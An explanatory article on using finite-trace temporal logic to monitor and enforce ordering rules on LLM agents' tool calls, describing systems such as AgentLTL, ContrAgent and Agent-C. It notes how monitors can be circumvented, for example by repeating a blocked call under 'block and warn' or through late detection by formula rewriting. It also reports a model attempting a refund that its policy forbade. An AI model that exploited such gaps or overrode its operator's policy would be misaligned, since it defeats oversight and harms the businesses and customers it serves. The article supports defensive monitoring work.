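# Temporal logic rules over the tool calls of language-model agents

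## What does it mean for an agent's run to satisfy a temporal rule?

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts by calling functions, known as tools, that read a file, query a database, send an email or make a payment. The program around the model can record these calls, which lets people check a run against rules about their order, such as "confirm before paying" or "send nothing outside after reading a secret". Linear temporal logic gives such rules an exact meaning. Computer scientists have used it since 1977 to describe how programs should behave over time, and since 2025 several research groups have applied it to agents.

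### From the agent loop to the trace

Given a task, the model proposes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments. The program around the model, called the harness, passes the call to the tool or refuses it, then adds the result to the text the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model stops. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, records each step's number and the tool's name, arguments and result. Such a record is called an event. The finite sequence of events from one run is a trace, and the part of a trace recorded so far is a prefix. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) justify watching the calls rather than the model's reasoning on the grounds that the reasoning has effects outside the model only through the calls it leads to.

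Consider an office agent with an invoice to settle. Its run has four events:

- e1: `read_file(/hr/salaries.csv)`
- e2: `ask_user("pay invoice 17, 400 euros, to Acme?")`, and the user answers yes
- e3: `pay(17, 400, Acme)`
- e4: `send_email(receipt, to Acme)`

The agent's owner has set three rules. Rule A forbids any payment before the user says yes. Rule B forbids the agent from sending anything externally after it has read a secret. Rule C requires a receipt after every payment.

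Each of the four calls is legitimate alone. An office agent may well need the salary file, asking the user is harmless, the user approved the payment, and suppliers expect receipts. Yet the run breaks Rule B, because an email leaves the company after the agent has read the salaries. (The rule concerns order only. The run breaks it even if the receipt contains nothing from the salary file.)

A filter that checks each call on its own cannot detect this. If e1 moves to the end, the agent asks, pays, sends the receipt and only then opens the salary file. This new run contains the same four calls but breaks none of the three rules. A filter without memory allows or refuses each call regardless of what came earlier, so it either allows the whole bad run or blocks at least one call in the good one. Making the filter stricter doesn't help much, because if the harness refused every email to outsiders,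 no payment to Acme could satisfy Rule C.

Xiao and colleagues make the same point with a two-part refund policy. The policy caps the refund amount, which the harness can check from the arguments of the refund call, but it also requires an earlier approval, which those arguments do not contain. Grading the agent's final answer fails for a similar reason, since the answer may not show which calls the agent made. Elkoussy and Perez describe two runs of an agent that answers questions about a code repository. The agent searches and reads files before answering in one run and retrieves nothing in the other, yet its answers are identical.

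*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most defences still check tool calls one at a time. It acknowledges that a programmer can give such a rule some memory of earlier calls by writing enough custom code. A temporal formula does the same in one line and has the same meaning in every harness that implements the logic.

### The operators and their meaning

Formulas describe a trace through atomic propositions, statements that are true or false at a single event. The three rules need five of them.

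| Event | Call | Propositions true at the event |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | read the salary file | read_secret |
| e2 | ask the user, answer yes | yes |
| e3 | pay Acme | pay |
| e4 | email the receipt to Acme | send_external, receipt |

Someone has to choose these propositions, and the choice matters. For example, in the table, the payment does not count as an external send, although it also carries information to Acme.

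The logic for finite traces goes by the name LTLf. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, build its formulas from propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "next" (X) and "until" (U). A formula is true or false at a position of a trace. For a trace π with events numbered from 1 to n, the notation π, i ⊨ φ means that the formula φ holds at event i:

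- π, i ⊨ p, for a proposition p, when p is true at event i.
- π, i ⊨ ¬φ when φ does not hold at i.
- π, i ⊨ φ ∧ ψ when φ and ψ both hold at i.
- π, i ⊨ X φ when i < n and φ holds at i + 1.
- π, i ⊨ φ U ψ when ψ holds at some event k, with i ≤ k ≤ n, and φ holds at every event from i up to but not including k.

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at the trace's first event. The remaining operators are abbreviations. "Or" (∨) comes from "not" and "and" in the usual way, and φ → ψ ("if φ then ψ") is short for ¬φ ∨ ψ. The formula F φ ("eventually") is short for true U φ, so it holds when φ holds now or at some later event. The formula G φ ("always") is short for ¬F¬φ, so it holds when φ holds now and at every later event up to the last.

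Because the clause for X requires i < n, X φ is false at the last event of a run, whatever φ is. X pay is true at e2, since e3 is a payment, but X pay and X ¬pay are both false at e4 because there is no next event. LTLf therefore also has a weak next, written here as Xw, with Xw φ defined as ¬X¬φ. It means "if there is a next event, φ holds at it", so it is true at the last event for any φ.

A rule needs the strong next, X, if the next event must happen, and the weak next, Xw, if the next event merely must not be something. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, use the example of a delivery agent under the rule G(low → X charge), which says that charging must come next after every low-battery event. A trace that ends with a low battery breaks this rule, as it should, because the agent never charged after that event. A ban on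 two payments in a row needs Xw instead. Written as G(pay → X ¬pay), it fails on every run that ends with a payment, even if that is the only payment. With Xw, ending with a payment does not in itself break the rule. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, found this mistake in a standard template for workflow rules. The template was supposed to keep task B from coming directly after task A, but on finite traces its strong next also prevented A from being the last task, which none of the informal descriptions mentioned.

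Until has a weak form too. The formula φ U ψ can hold only if ψ actually arrives, while the weak until, φ W ψ, stands for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ and also holds if φ simply stays true to the end. (It is easy to muddle the operands. De Giacomo and Vardi's own prose gloss of U has them the wrong way round, though their formal clause is correct.)

The three rules now read:

- Rule A: (¬pay) W yes
- Rule B: G(read_secret → G ¬send_external)
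- Rule C: G(pay → F receipt)

Rule A shows why the weak form exists. Suppose the agent reads the salary file and stops. It has paid nobody, so it has not paid without permission, and (¬pay) W yes holds. The strong version, (¬pay) U yes, fails on that run because it requires a yes even if the agent never pays. Even the weak version captures only part of "confirm before paying", since it allows any number of payments after the first yes, whatever question that yes answered.

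### The three rules on the example

Rule A holds on the whole run because the first yes is at e2 and the only event before it, e1, is not a payment. It holds on the prefix e1 to e3 for the same reason.

The other two operators, F and G, are easiest to evaluate backwards from the last event. F φ holds at an event if φ holds there or F φ holds at the next event. G φ holds at an event if φ holds there and either the event is the last one or G φ holds at the next. The table shows whether each part of Rules B and C holds at every event, first for the full trace and then for a trace that stops after e3.

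| Trace | Formula | e1 | e2 | e3 | e4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 to e4 | G ¬send_external | false | false | false | false |
| e1 to e4 | read_secret → G ¬send_external | false | true | true | true |
| e1 to e4 | F receipt | true | true | true | true |
| e1 to e4 | pay → F receipt | true | true | true | true |
| e1 to e3 | G ¬send_external | true | true | true | – |
| e1 to e3 | read_secret → G ¬send_external | true | true | true | – |
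| e1 to e3 | F receipt | false | false | false | – |
| e1 to e3 | pay → F receipt | true | true | false | – |

A rule of the form G(...) holds on a trace when the formula in the brackets is true at every event. On the full trace, therefore, Rule C holds and Rule B fails. Rule B's entry is false at e1, where the agent read the secret, because of what happened later at e4. On the shorter trace, Rule B holds, but Rule C fails at e3 because the agent paid and no receipt followed.

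Rule B stays broken however the run continues, because nothing the agent does after e4 can take the email back. Rule C is broken on e1 to e3 only if the run really ended there. While the run could still continue, a monitor (a program that checks a run as it happens) must be able to report "undecided".

Rules B and C also conflict, though neither formula shows this alone. Once the agent has read the salaries and then paid, Rule C requires it to email Acme a receipt and Rule B forbids that email, so no continuation satisfies both rules. The run reached this point at e3, one event before the agent broke any rule about sending. After e2, the agent could still have satisfied all three rules by stopping.

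### Rules that hold because nothing happened

If the agent stops after e2, Rule C holds even though the trace contains no receipt. An implication is true when its first half is false, so pay → F receipt is true at every event that is not a payment, and a run without payments satisfies the rule. In Fionda and colleagues' delivery example, a trace in which the battery never runs low satisfies the charging rule whatever else happens in it.

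Most rules about order should hold when their trigger never occurs, since an agent that made no payment has no receipt to provide. But an agent that reads one harmless file and gives up also satisfies Rules A, B and C. If a report gives the share of compliant runs without the number of runs in which the trigger occurred, an agent that does very little can look excellent. A faulty check can have the same effect. If the harness records payments under the name `make_payment` but the proposition pay matches only `pay`, Rule C holds on every run.

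Workflow designers met the same problem before language-model agents existed. In their paper on *DECLARE*, a prototype system for managing business processes, Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst use the example of a hotel, where one rule is that a guest who checks out must also be charged, before or after. A guest who leaves without checking out never triggers the rule, so they can go without paying and the system cannot enforce payment. Pesic and colleagues accept this as undesired but unavoidable. A designer who wants the charge in every case has to state it separately, as F charge.

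### Why finite traces need their own semantics

Linear temporal logic began as a logic of infinite traces, and some of its formulas mean something different on finite ones. The best-known example is G F p. On an infinite trace, it means that p happens infinitely often, since another p always follows. On a finite trace, it means only that p is true at the last event, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, and F G p means the same. No event follows the last one, so F p holds there only if p does. If p does hold there, F p also holds at every earlier event.

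Any run that ends with a question to the user satisfies G F ask_user, so this rule does not ensure that an agent keeps consulting its user, as its writer might hope. The example run satisfies G F receipt, but it would not if the agent opened one more file after e4. G(p → F q), the form of Rule C, still means that every p coincides with a q or is followed by one before the trace ends.

Some combinations of rules can be satisfied by an infinite trace but not by a finite one. Suppose the rules require that a question occurs, every question has a later answer, every answer has a later question, and no event is both. An infinite conversation can satisfy all four rules by alternating questions and answers forever, but a finite one can't, because its last question or answer lacks the later event it requires. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali use a formula of this form to show that checkers built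 for infinite traces can go wrong on finite ones by accepting behaviour for a formula that no finite trace satisfies.

Many tools treated a finite trace as an infinite one by padding it with an "end" event that repeats forever and makes every other proposition false. De Giacomo and colleagues worked out when this padding is safe. They found it safe for every standard DECLARE template except the one with the misplaced next, which helps explain why people mixed up the two settings for so long. Rules A, B and C are instances of safe templates (precedence, negation succession and response), so both readings give the same verdicts on them. The padding is not safe for G F receipt. The example run satisfies this rule, but the padded run does not, because no receipt occurs after the end.

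### How the logic reached agents

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, worked with runs that need not end because he wanted to prove properties of operating systems and other programs that don't normally halt. He took the operators F and G from an existing logic of tense. The formulas he lists include G(p → F q), which has the form of Rule C, and G(p → G q), which has the form of Rule B. He used the first for an operating system that answers every request. The paper has no "until" operator, so Rule A's form was added later.

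In 2007, DECLARE extended these formulas from programs to office work. It permits any action that breaks no rule, because its designers objected to ordinary workflow software prescribing a process step by step. Users draw the rules from graphical templates, each based on a temporal formula. For instance, the response template can ensure that the hotel later bills every room service. The approach carries over well to language models, which also choose their own path through a task.

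Planning researchers and workflow designers had been using temporal logic on finite traces for years when De Giacomo and Vardi examined the practice in 2013. They showed that LTLf can express exactly what first-order logic can express about finite sequences, which leaves out some simple patterns, such as "the trace has an even number of events". They proposed a richer logic that covers those patterns, but work on agents has mostly used LTLf and related logics.

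Recent work applies temporal logic to agents' tool calls. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) combines temporal formulas with hooks in the agent's code to check its traces. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a procedure that tests each proposed call before releasing it, and proves that adding a released call to a compliant trace keeps the trace compliant. In 2026, Elkoussy and Perez used one set of formulas to score finished runs, block calls and train a model. They name DECLARE as the direct motivation for their language. Xiao and colleagues turn LTLf formulas into small automata that can check a run live or afterwards. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* uses metric first-order temporal logic, a more expressive relative whose formulas can also refer to the data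 inside the calls.

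## How is a rule checked while the agent is still running?

To stop the email at e4, the harness has to check the run before the email is sent. It adds the proposed call to the recorded prefix and checks the longer prefix against each rule. The rest of the run is still unknown, so the check must determine whether the rule holds on that prefix and whether later events could change the result.

### Four verdicts on a prefix

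A rule is permanently satisfied on a prefix if every continuation, including stopping immediately, satisfies it, and permanently violated if every such continuation violates it. Otherwise, the verdict is provisional. The rule is currently satisfied if the run would comply by stopping now, and currently violated if it would not. When the run ends, the current verdict becomes final. A prefix that permanently violates a rule is called a bad prefix.

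The example run produces all four verdicts:

| After event | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| e2 | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| e3 | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently violated |
| e4 | permanently satisfied | permanently violated | currently satisfied |

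The user's yes at e2 settles Rule A, so the harness could stop checking it there.

Some monitors merge the two provisional verdicts into one. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart use three values: true, false and inconclusive. They argue that two values mislead, and give the example of a rule that nothing bad may happen before a program calls its initialisation function. If neither has happened yet, a two-valued monitor has to answer true or false even though the rule could still be satisfied or broken. But they assume that runs never end, whereas an agent's run does. For Rule C, the verdict would be "inconclusive" both after e2, when the agent may stop, and after e3, when it may not.

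*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) applies the four verdicts to business processes. In its example of a registration process, anyone who pays must also accept the regulations, either before or after paying. If someone pays first, the constraint is currently violated until they accept the regulations, after which it is permanently satisfied.

### From a formula to an automaton

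The standard way to keep a monitor from rereading the whole trace after every event is to translate the formula into a deterministic finite automaton. The automaton has a fixed set of states, and each state has exactly one move for every combination of true and false propositions. Some states are accepting, and a trace satisfies the formula if it ends in one of them.

Rule B, G(read_secret → G ¬send_external), needs three states:

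| State | What has happened | Moves | Accepting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 (start) | the agent has read no secret | to B1 on read_secret alone, to B2 on read_secret together with send_external, otherwise stays | yes | currently satisfied |
| B1 | the agent has read a secret and sent nothing outside since | to B2 on send_external, otherwise stays | yes | currently satisfied |
| B2 | the agent has sent something outside after reading a secret, or in the same call | never leaves | no | permanently violated |

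The direct move from B0 to B2 covers a single call that both reads a secret and sends something out. Rule B forbids such a call because G applies to the current event as well as later ones.

Rule C, G(pay → F receipt), needs two states:

| State | What has happened | Moves | Accepting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 (start) | no receipt is due | to C1 on pay without receipt, otherwise stays | yes | currently satisfied |
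| C1 | a receipt is due | to C0 on receipt, otherwise stays | no | currently violated |

Over e1 to e4, the automaton for Rule B passes through B1, B1, B1 and B2, while the one for Rule C passes through C0, C0, C1 and C0. (Rule C's automaton does not count. Two payments followed by one receipt bring it back to C0.)

A rule is permanently violated once its automaton can no longer reach an accepting state, and permanently satisfied once it can no longer reach a non-accepting one. A program can compute the verdict for every state before the agent starts, so the monitor only has to look it up. Rule C never gets a permanent verdict because its automaton can always move between C0 and C1.

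### The cost of automata, and rewriting instead

With an automaton, each check takes one lookup per rule, however long the run has become. Building the automaton takes much more computation. *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2026) explains that the smallest automaton for an LTLf formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. If the number of states grows as 2^(2^n), it exceeds four billion at n = 5.

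The rules people write in practice tend to need much smaller monitors than the worst case. Bauer and colleagues built monitors from a well-known collection of real-world specifications, and almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. Their method also produces the smallest possible deterministic monitor for a formula.

Another approach is to build no automaton and instead rewrite the formula after each event, so that it describes what the rest of the run must satisfy. ContrAgent, the system of Xiao and colleagues, does this when it checks a run. A proposition becomes true or false according to the event, and the temporal operators unfold as follows:

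- G φ becomes (φ rewritten) ∧ G φ.
- F φ becomes (φ rewritten) ∨ F φ.
- φ U ψ becomes (ψ rewritten) ∨ ((φ rewritten) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

For Rule B, e1 turns the formula into G ¬send_external after simplification. The next two events leave it unchanged, and e4 turns it into false. Rule C stays unchanged until e3 adds F receipt to it, and e4 removes that part. The rewritten formulas correspond exactly to the states in the tables above, three for Rule B and two for Rule C.

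Rewriting also shows where the double exponential comes from. The remaining formula always combines parts of the original using "and", "or" and "not". With n independent parts, there are 2^(2^n) combinations that differ in meaning. An automaton built in advance may need a state for each one, whereas rewriting produces only the combinations that the run reaches.

However, rewriting can report a violation late. ContrAgent reports a permanent violation when the remaining formula simplifies to false, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this may happen some time after the first bad prefix. Suppose a single formula requires a receipt after every payment and forbids receipts after a secret has been read. After e3, the remaining formula includes both F receipt and G ¬receipt. No continuation satisfies both, but simple rules for simplifying "true" and "false" don't detect this. If the agent then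 only opens files, the formula stays the same, and rewriting detects the violation only when the agent sends a receipt or the run ends.

Bauer and colleagues object to this kind of monitoring for this reason. They argue that a monitor should report at the first bad prefix. A system that rewrites formulas could do so by testing after each event whether the remaining formula is still satisfiable, but this would require a much harder computation per call.

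### What a harness can enforce by refusing calls

If a proposed call would create a bad prefix, the harness can refuse it. ContrAgent does this before the tool runs and removes the refused call from the monitored trace. By default, it sends the model a message that identifies the rule and, where possible, the action that should come first. The owner can also set it to redirect the call to a safer one or pass the decision to a human.

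Some propositions depend on a tool's result, so ContrAgent can evaluate them only after the tool returns. It can then withhold the result from the model, but this doesn't undo anything the tool did. ContrAgent also pairs each rule with an assumption about the agent's environment, for example that a policy service supplies valid authorisations. This lets it report whether the agent made a mistake or the service failed.

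Refusal cannot enforce every rule. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which Xiao and colleagues build on, showed that a monitor that can only halt a run can enforce only safety properties. Every violation of a safety property has a bad prefix, a finite beginning of the run after which no continuation can satisfy the rule.

Rule C illustrates why. When the agent proposes the payment at e3, the monitor can halt the run, but this also prevents the run e1 to e4, which satisfies Rule C. If the monitor allows the payment, the agent may stop right afterwards, and halting the run can't produce the missing receipt. The same problem arises whenever a compliant run has a prefix that does not comply. On finite traces, a rule is therefore a safety property exactly when every prefix of a compliant run also complies. Rules A and B meet this condition, but Rule C does not, and neither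 does the strong version of Rule A, (¬pay) U yes, which does not hold on e1 alone.

If a harness refuses one call but lets the agent continue instead of halting it, the agent may find another way forward that complies with the rule. But the harness still can't make the model take a required action, such as sending a receipt. Existing systems handle these response obligations in different ways.

Before each call, AgentLTL checks the prefix extended with that call against the rules that Elkoussy and Perez class as enforceable, meaning that at least one bad prefix exists for them. It scores other rules, such as F receipt, after the run. Enforceability is a looser condition than safety, which requires a bad prefix for every violation. For instance, Rules A and C joined by "and" count as enforceable because paying before any yes permanently violates the combination, but a missing receipt would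 still go undetected until the end.

AgentLTL also gives each enforceable rule a severity level. The mildest only logs a warning. "Block and warn" refuses the call, but executes it if the model immediately repeats it with identical arguments. "Soft block" refuses repeated calls too, and ends the run after a set number of refused attempts. "Hard stop" ends the run immediately. The level can determine whether a rule prevents a violation. If the owner sets Rule A to "block and warn", an agent can pay without a yes by proposing the same payment twice in a row.

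ContrAgent reminds the agent of actions that a rule requires. The rule G(pay → X receipt), for example, requires the receipt to be the next action, so ContrAgent sends the reminder as soon as the payment goes through and refuses any other call. The agent can then only send the receipt or stop. Rule C sets no deadline, so ContrAgent keeps it pending until the session ends. It then prompts the agent for any receipt still due and records a failure if none follows.

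Deadlines make response rules easier to enforce. AgentLTL can express "a receipt within five steps of the payment". If five steps pass without a receipt, the run so far is a bad prefix. A run that ends sooner without a receipt also breaks the rule, but it has no bad prefix.

Agent-C, the system described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks the rules when the model tries to end the run. When the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call, Agent-C adds an "end" event to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to a solver, a program that searches for a way to make a set of logical formulas true. If the trace satisfies the rules, the run finishes normally. Otherwise it finishes with an error status, which indicates that some required calls may be missing. An agent that paid at e3 and then gave its final answer would get this error. Agent-C's proof of compliance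 covers only runs that finish normally, so whether a receipt follows the payment again depends on the model.

### Preconditions as rules about the past

"Confirm before paying" is easier to check if the rule looks backwards. When the agent proposes a payment, the harness already has the record of everything that came before, and it only needs to know whether a yes is in it. Past-time operators express this directly:

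- π, i ⊨ Y φ ("previously") when i > 1 and φ holds at i − 1.
- π, i ⊨ O φ ("once") when φ holds at i or at some earlier event.
- π, i ⊨ H φ ("historically") when φ holds at i and at every earlier event.
- π, i ⊨ φ S ψ ("since") when ψ holds at some event k ≤ i and φ holds at every event after k up to and including i.

In past-time logic, Rule A becomes G(pay → O yes), which holds on exactly the same traces as (¬pay) W yes. Cohen and Peled use past-time logic in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification* for monitors that a language model writes from English sentences. One of their example rules has the same form as Rule A: a robot had to go to the repair station before entering sleep mode.

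The part after G in such a rule depends only on recorded events, so it is true or false at each of them. If this past formula has held at every event so far, the agent could stop now and comply, so the prefix is not bad. If it has failed at some event, the prefix is bad because no later event can undo the failure. A monitor can therefore evaluate the formula directly on the prefix and never report a violation late. Brunello and colleagues prove this for every rule on finite traces that consists of G followed by a formula without future operators.

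They also recount an older result that rules of this form capture exactly the safety properties that the logic can express. So if a harness can only halt runs, these rules cover everything expressible in the logic that it can enforce. In this form, Rule B becomes G(send_external → ¬O read_secret). Rule C can't be written this way because it isn't a safety property.

To check a past formula, the monitor stores one truth value for each temporal operator and updates it at every event:

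- Y φ now = φ at the previous event (false at the first event).
- O φ now = φ now, or O φ at the previous event.
- H φ now = φ now, and H φ at the previous event (at the first event, just φ).
- φ S ψ now = ψ now, or (φ now and φ S ψ at the previous event).

The "since" operator, S, is useful when something can invalidate an approval. Suppose the user approves a payment of 400 euros, and the agent then edits the invoice and pays it. This payment violates the rule G(pay → (¬edit S yes)), which allows a payment only if the user has said yes and the agent has not edited the invoice since.

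| Event | O yes | pay → O yes | ¬edit S yes | pay → (¬edit S yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | true | true | true | true |
| edit | true | true | false | true |
| pay | true | true | false | false |

Rule A passes, since a yes came before the payment. The stricter rule fails. The edit sets the stored value of ¬edit S yes to false, and at the payment it stays false because the previous value is false and no new yes has arrived. A harness that checks calls in advance would refuse this payment, and a second yes after the edit would make it acceptable. (Here "earlier" means earlier in the record, though causal versions of the logic exist for calls that run in parallel.)

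Any rule written with past operators can also be written with future operators alone. This follows from De Giacomo and Vardi's result that LTLf has the same expressive power as first-order logic on finite sequences, since first-order logic can describe the past operators. For example, it can express O yes as "there is an event, no later than the current one, at which yes is true."

Past-time operators make formulas shorter. Without them, the rule about edits becomes ((¬pay) W yes) ∧ G(edit → ((¬pay) W yes)), which states the same condition once for the start of the run and again for every edit. Nicolas Markey proved in 2003 that the difference in length can be exponential.

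Formulas without future operators also need smaller automata, of only singly exponential size, because a monitor that stores k truth values has at most 2^k states. In practice, the monitor can store just the k values and not build the automaton.

### When the agent can meet each rule but not all of them

Checking rules one at a time misses some violations that have already become unavoidable, such as the conflict between Rules B and C after e3. Those rules conflict only because the receipt must go to Acme, which makes every receipt an external send (G(receipt → send_external)). The formulas as written treat receipt and send_external as separate propositions, so a receipt filed in the company's own archive would satisfy both rules.

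Running the two automata side by side reveals the dead end. After e3 they are in the pair of states (B1, C1). Only a receipt leads out of C1, but it also moves the other automaton to B2. The combined rule is therefore permanently violated at (B1, C1), although neither rule is permanently violated on its own.

An agent can also reach this pair by paying first and reading the salary file before it sends the receipt. In that order, reading the file makes the combined rule impossible to satisfy. A monitor for that rule would refuse the payment in the original run and the file read in this one.

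*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints* handles conflicts between constraints by running a local monitor for each constraint and a global monitor for all of them together. In its registration process, one constraint requires a later task and another forbids two tasks from occurring in the same trace, so a trace can reach a point where no continuation satisfies both.

Testing the rules before deployment doesn't generally reveal such a conflict. ContrAgent tests whether all the rules in its library can hold in the same run, and Rules B and C can, for example if the agent never touches the salary file. During the run, ContrAgent checks each rule separately. Under its published procedure, it would allow the payment at e3, refuse the email at e4, and then, at the end of the session, prompt the agent to send the receipt that ContrAgent had refused. AgentLTL would also refuse the email and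 mark Rule C as broken afterwards.

Xiao and colleagues check each rule separately so that they can report which one was broken and avoid merging a whole policy into one large formula. They encode 37 rules for one customer-service benchmark. Even if each rule needed only two states, merging them could produce 2^37, or about 137 billion, combinations of states. A single run visits few of these, but to detect a dead end the monitor has to search ahead from the run's current state.

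Agent-C treats the whole specification as one formula. For each proposed call, it uses a solver to search for a continuation that would satisfy the formula. In its proofs, a trace is compliant if it can still be completed in line with the rules, even if it doesn't satisfy them yet.

Its rule language can express both rules. Rule B says that no external email comes after the reading of a secret file, and Rule C says that an email to Acme comes after every payment to Acme. When the agent proposes e3, the solver would have to find a continuation that contains an email to Acme but no external email. None exists, so Agent-C would refuse the payment and stop the run from entering the dead end. (This follows from the published definitions, not from an experiment.)

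After a refusal, Agent-C has the model generate a different call. With open-weight models, it can go back to the point where the model chose the tool's name and continue from there, but with models behind a commercial interface, it has to prompt the model again from the start. If a fixed number of attempts all fail, it records an error message for the model to read at the next step.

The agent could then finish without paying the invoice, and all three rules would still hold. Agent-C would not have refused e1, which caused the problem, because an agent that has read the salaries can still comply by doing nothing more. The owner could change this by adding F pay to the specification. No continuation of e1 would then satisfy all the rules, so Agent-C would stop the agent from opening the salary file until it had paid and sent the receipt. However, if the user declined the payment, the run could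 end only with an error.

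## What should count as an event, and what may a rule say about it?

Rules A, B and C treat a call as a single step, but a call takes time and can fail, and the harness may refuse it before the tool runs. Someone has to decide when `pay` or `yes` becomes true, and the same formula can allow or forbid the same run depending on that decision.

### Four moments of one call

The model proposes a call by writing it. The call starts when the harness passes it to the tool, returns when the tool sends back a result, and succeeds if the tool did what the call specified.

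*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* gives the example of a shop whose customer-service agent must authenticate a customer before reading an order. The agent looks up the customer's email address with `find_user_id_by_email` and reads the order with `get_order_details`. The table shows whether the rule allows a proposed call to `get_order_details`, given the status of the lookup and the point at which a lookup counts as authentication.

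| What happened to the lookup | Counts when proposed | Counts when started | Counts when returned | Counts when it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the harness refused it | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| it is still running | allowed | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| it returned "user not found" | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| it returned a customer's ID | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

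Only the last column gives the shop the protection it wants. Agent-C's version of the rule therefore checks the lookup's result, so the error message does not count as authentication. It also requires that the order exists and belongs to the customer the lookup found.

An action that a rule restricts should generally count as an event as soon as the agent proposes it, while a step that gives permission should count only once it succeeds. For example, if a rule restricts `get_order_details` and the harness counts the call only when it returns, the tool will already have fetched the customer's data by the time the harness detects a violation.

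Some calls, such as payments, need both treatments. Rule A restricts payments, so it should apply when the agent proposes one. Rule C requires a receipt for money that has moved, so only a successful payment should trigger it. With two propositions, the rules become G(pay_proposed → O yes) and G(pay_succeeded → F receipt). In Rule B, read_secret should become true when the file's contents return. If the file server denies access to `/hr/salaries.csv`, the agent has not seen the contents, and the harness need not stop the email to Acme.

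Agent-C can't distinguish failed payments from successful ones when it applies Rule C. Its "After" predicate, which requires one call to follow another, tests only the arguments of the two calls, so a failed payment also creates an obligation to send a receipt.

The choice of events also affects what the operator X refers to. If a harness records the start and return of each call as separate events, and calls run one at a time, the event after the start of a payment is that payment's own return, so G(pay → X receipt) fails on every run with a payment. In ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues give each of the agent's actions one position in the trace and add the result to that position when it arrives, so X refers to the agent's next action.

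### What the harness knows before the tool runs

Before a call runs, the harness has the tool's name, the arguments and the results of all earlier calls. The new call's result does not exist yet. Agent-C therefore lets a rule refer to the results of earlier calls, but never to the result of the call under review or of a later one.

A harness can block a tool call only on the basis of what it knows before the call runs. It can refuse `read_file(/hr/salaries.csv)` because the path is in the arguments. It can't enforce "read no file that contains a salary" in the same way, because only the result shows what a file contains, and by then the tool has read it. Sending is easier to control because the text of an email is in the arguments, so the harness can inspect it before the email is sent.

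Agent-C and ContrAgent both leave refused calls out of the trace. To see why, suppose the agent proposes a payment too early, the harness refuses it, and the agent then asks the user, gets a yes, and pays. If the refused call stayed in the trace as an ordinary payment, G(pay → O yes) would be false for the rest of the run, even though no money moved without a yes. ContrAgent also undoes any change the refused call made to its counters.

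The drawback is that rules then can't refer to refusals, so no rule can end the session after three refused payments, for example. AgentLTL's "soft block" counts refusals outside the formulas, and Agent-C's rules can't refer to the error it records after its last failed attempt. A harness could keep each refused call in the trace with pay_refused true and pay false, so that rules can refer to refusals without breaking Rule A.

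A user's reply raises a different problem because it isn't a tool call. In the running example, the agent asks through the tool `ask_user`, so the user's yes is that tool's result, but many customer-service agents ask in ordinary conversation. For its experiments, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* added a tool named `action_confirmed` that only records the user's approval in the trace. ContrAgent instead has a predicate that searches the model's input for a pattern.

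### Where propositions come from

The examples below apply ContrAgent's predicates to the office agent, except for the last one, which comes from Agent-C's rule about orders.

| Source | Example | True when |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `Call(pay)` | the agent calls `pay` |
| Argument | `ArgHas(read_file, path, "/hr/")` | the path contains `/hr/` |
| Returned data | `OutHas(ask_user, "yes")` | the user's answer contains "yes" |
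| Session counter | `Cnt(pay) ≤ 2` | the agent has made at most two payments |
| Stored context | `Match(to, supplier_email)` | the recipient is the address that the harness stored earlier |
| The tool's own state | `state(order_belongs_to(order_id))` equals the customer's ID | the database lists this customer as the order's owner |

Each ContrAgent predicate is a fixed test of the current action and the session's stored data, with no model involved. The full catalogue also includes tests of the caller's permissions, response length, token use and the time since an earlier event.

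Counters keep formulas and automata small. Without a counter, "at most two payments" becomes ¬F(pay ∧ X F(pay ∧ X F pay)), and the automaton needs one state for each count from 0 to the limit and one for the violation, so a limit of 100 requires 102 states. With a counter, the rule for that limit is G(Cnt(pay) ≤ 100). The harness counts the payments, and the automaton needs only two states for any limit.

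### The refund to the original card

Some rules depend on facts that appear in neither the call nor the trace. In one test scenario from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, a shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A customer who paid by credit card insists on a refund to PayPal. The PayPal account belongs to the customer, so the refund call looks normal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted this refund even though its instructions included the policy.

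Agent-C can check the policy with a state query, a function that reads a tool's data without changing it. The tool's developers have to supply the function. The condition on the refund call is:

`state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true || contains(payment, "gift_card")`

Just before the call, Agent-C runs `payment_method_same` to compare the proposed payment method with the one in the order's record. With this check in place, the agent refused the PayPal refund and passed the case to a human.

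The second half of the condition is weaker than the policy because it accepts any payment identifier containing "gift_card", whether or not the card exists or belongs to the customer. Unless the tool or another rule checks this, a refund to a stranger's gift card would pass. A second state query could add the missing check.

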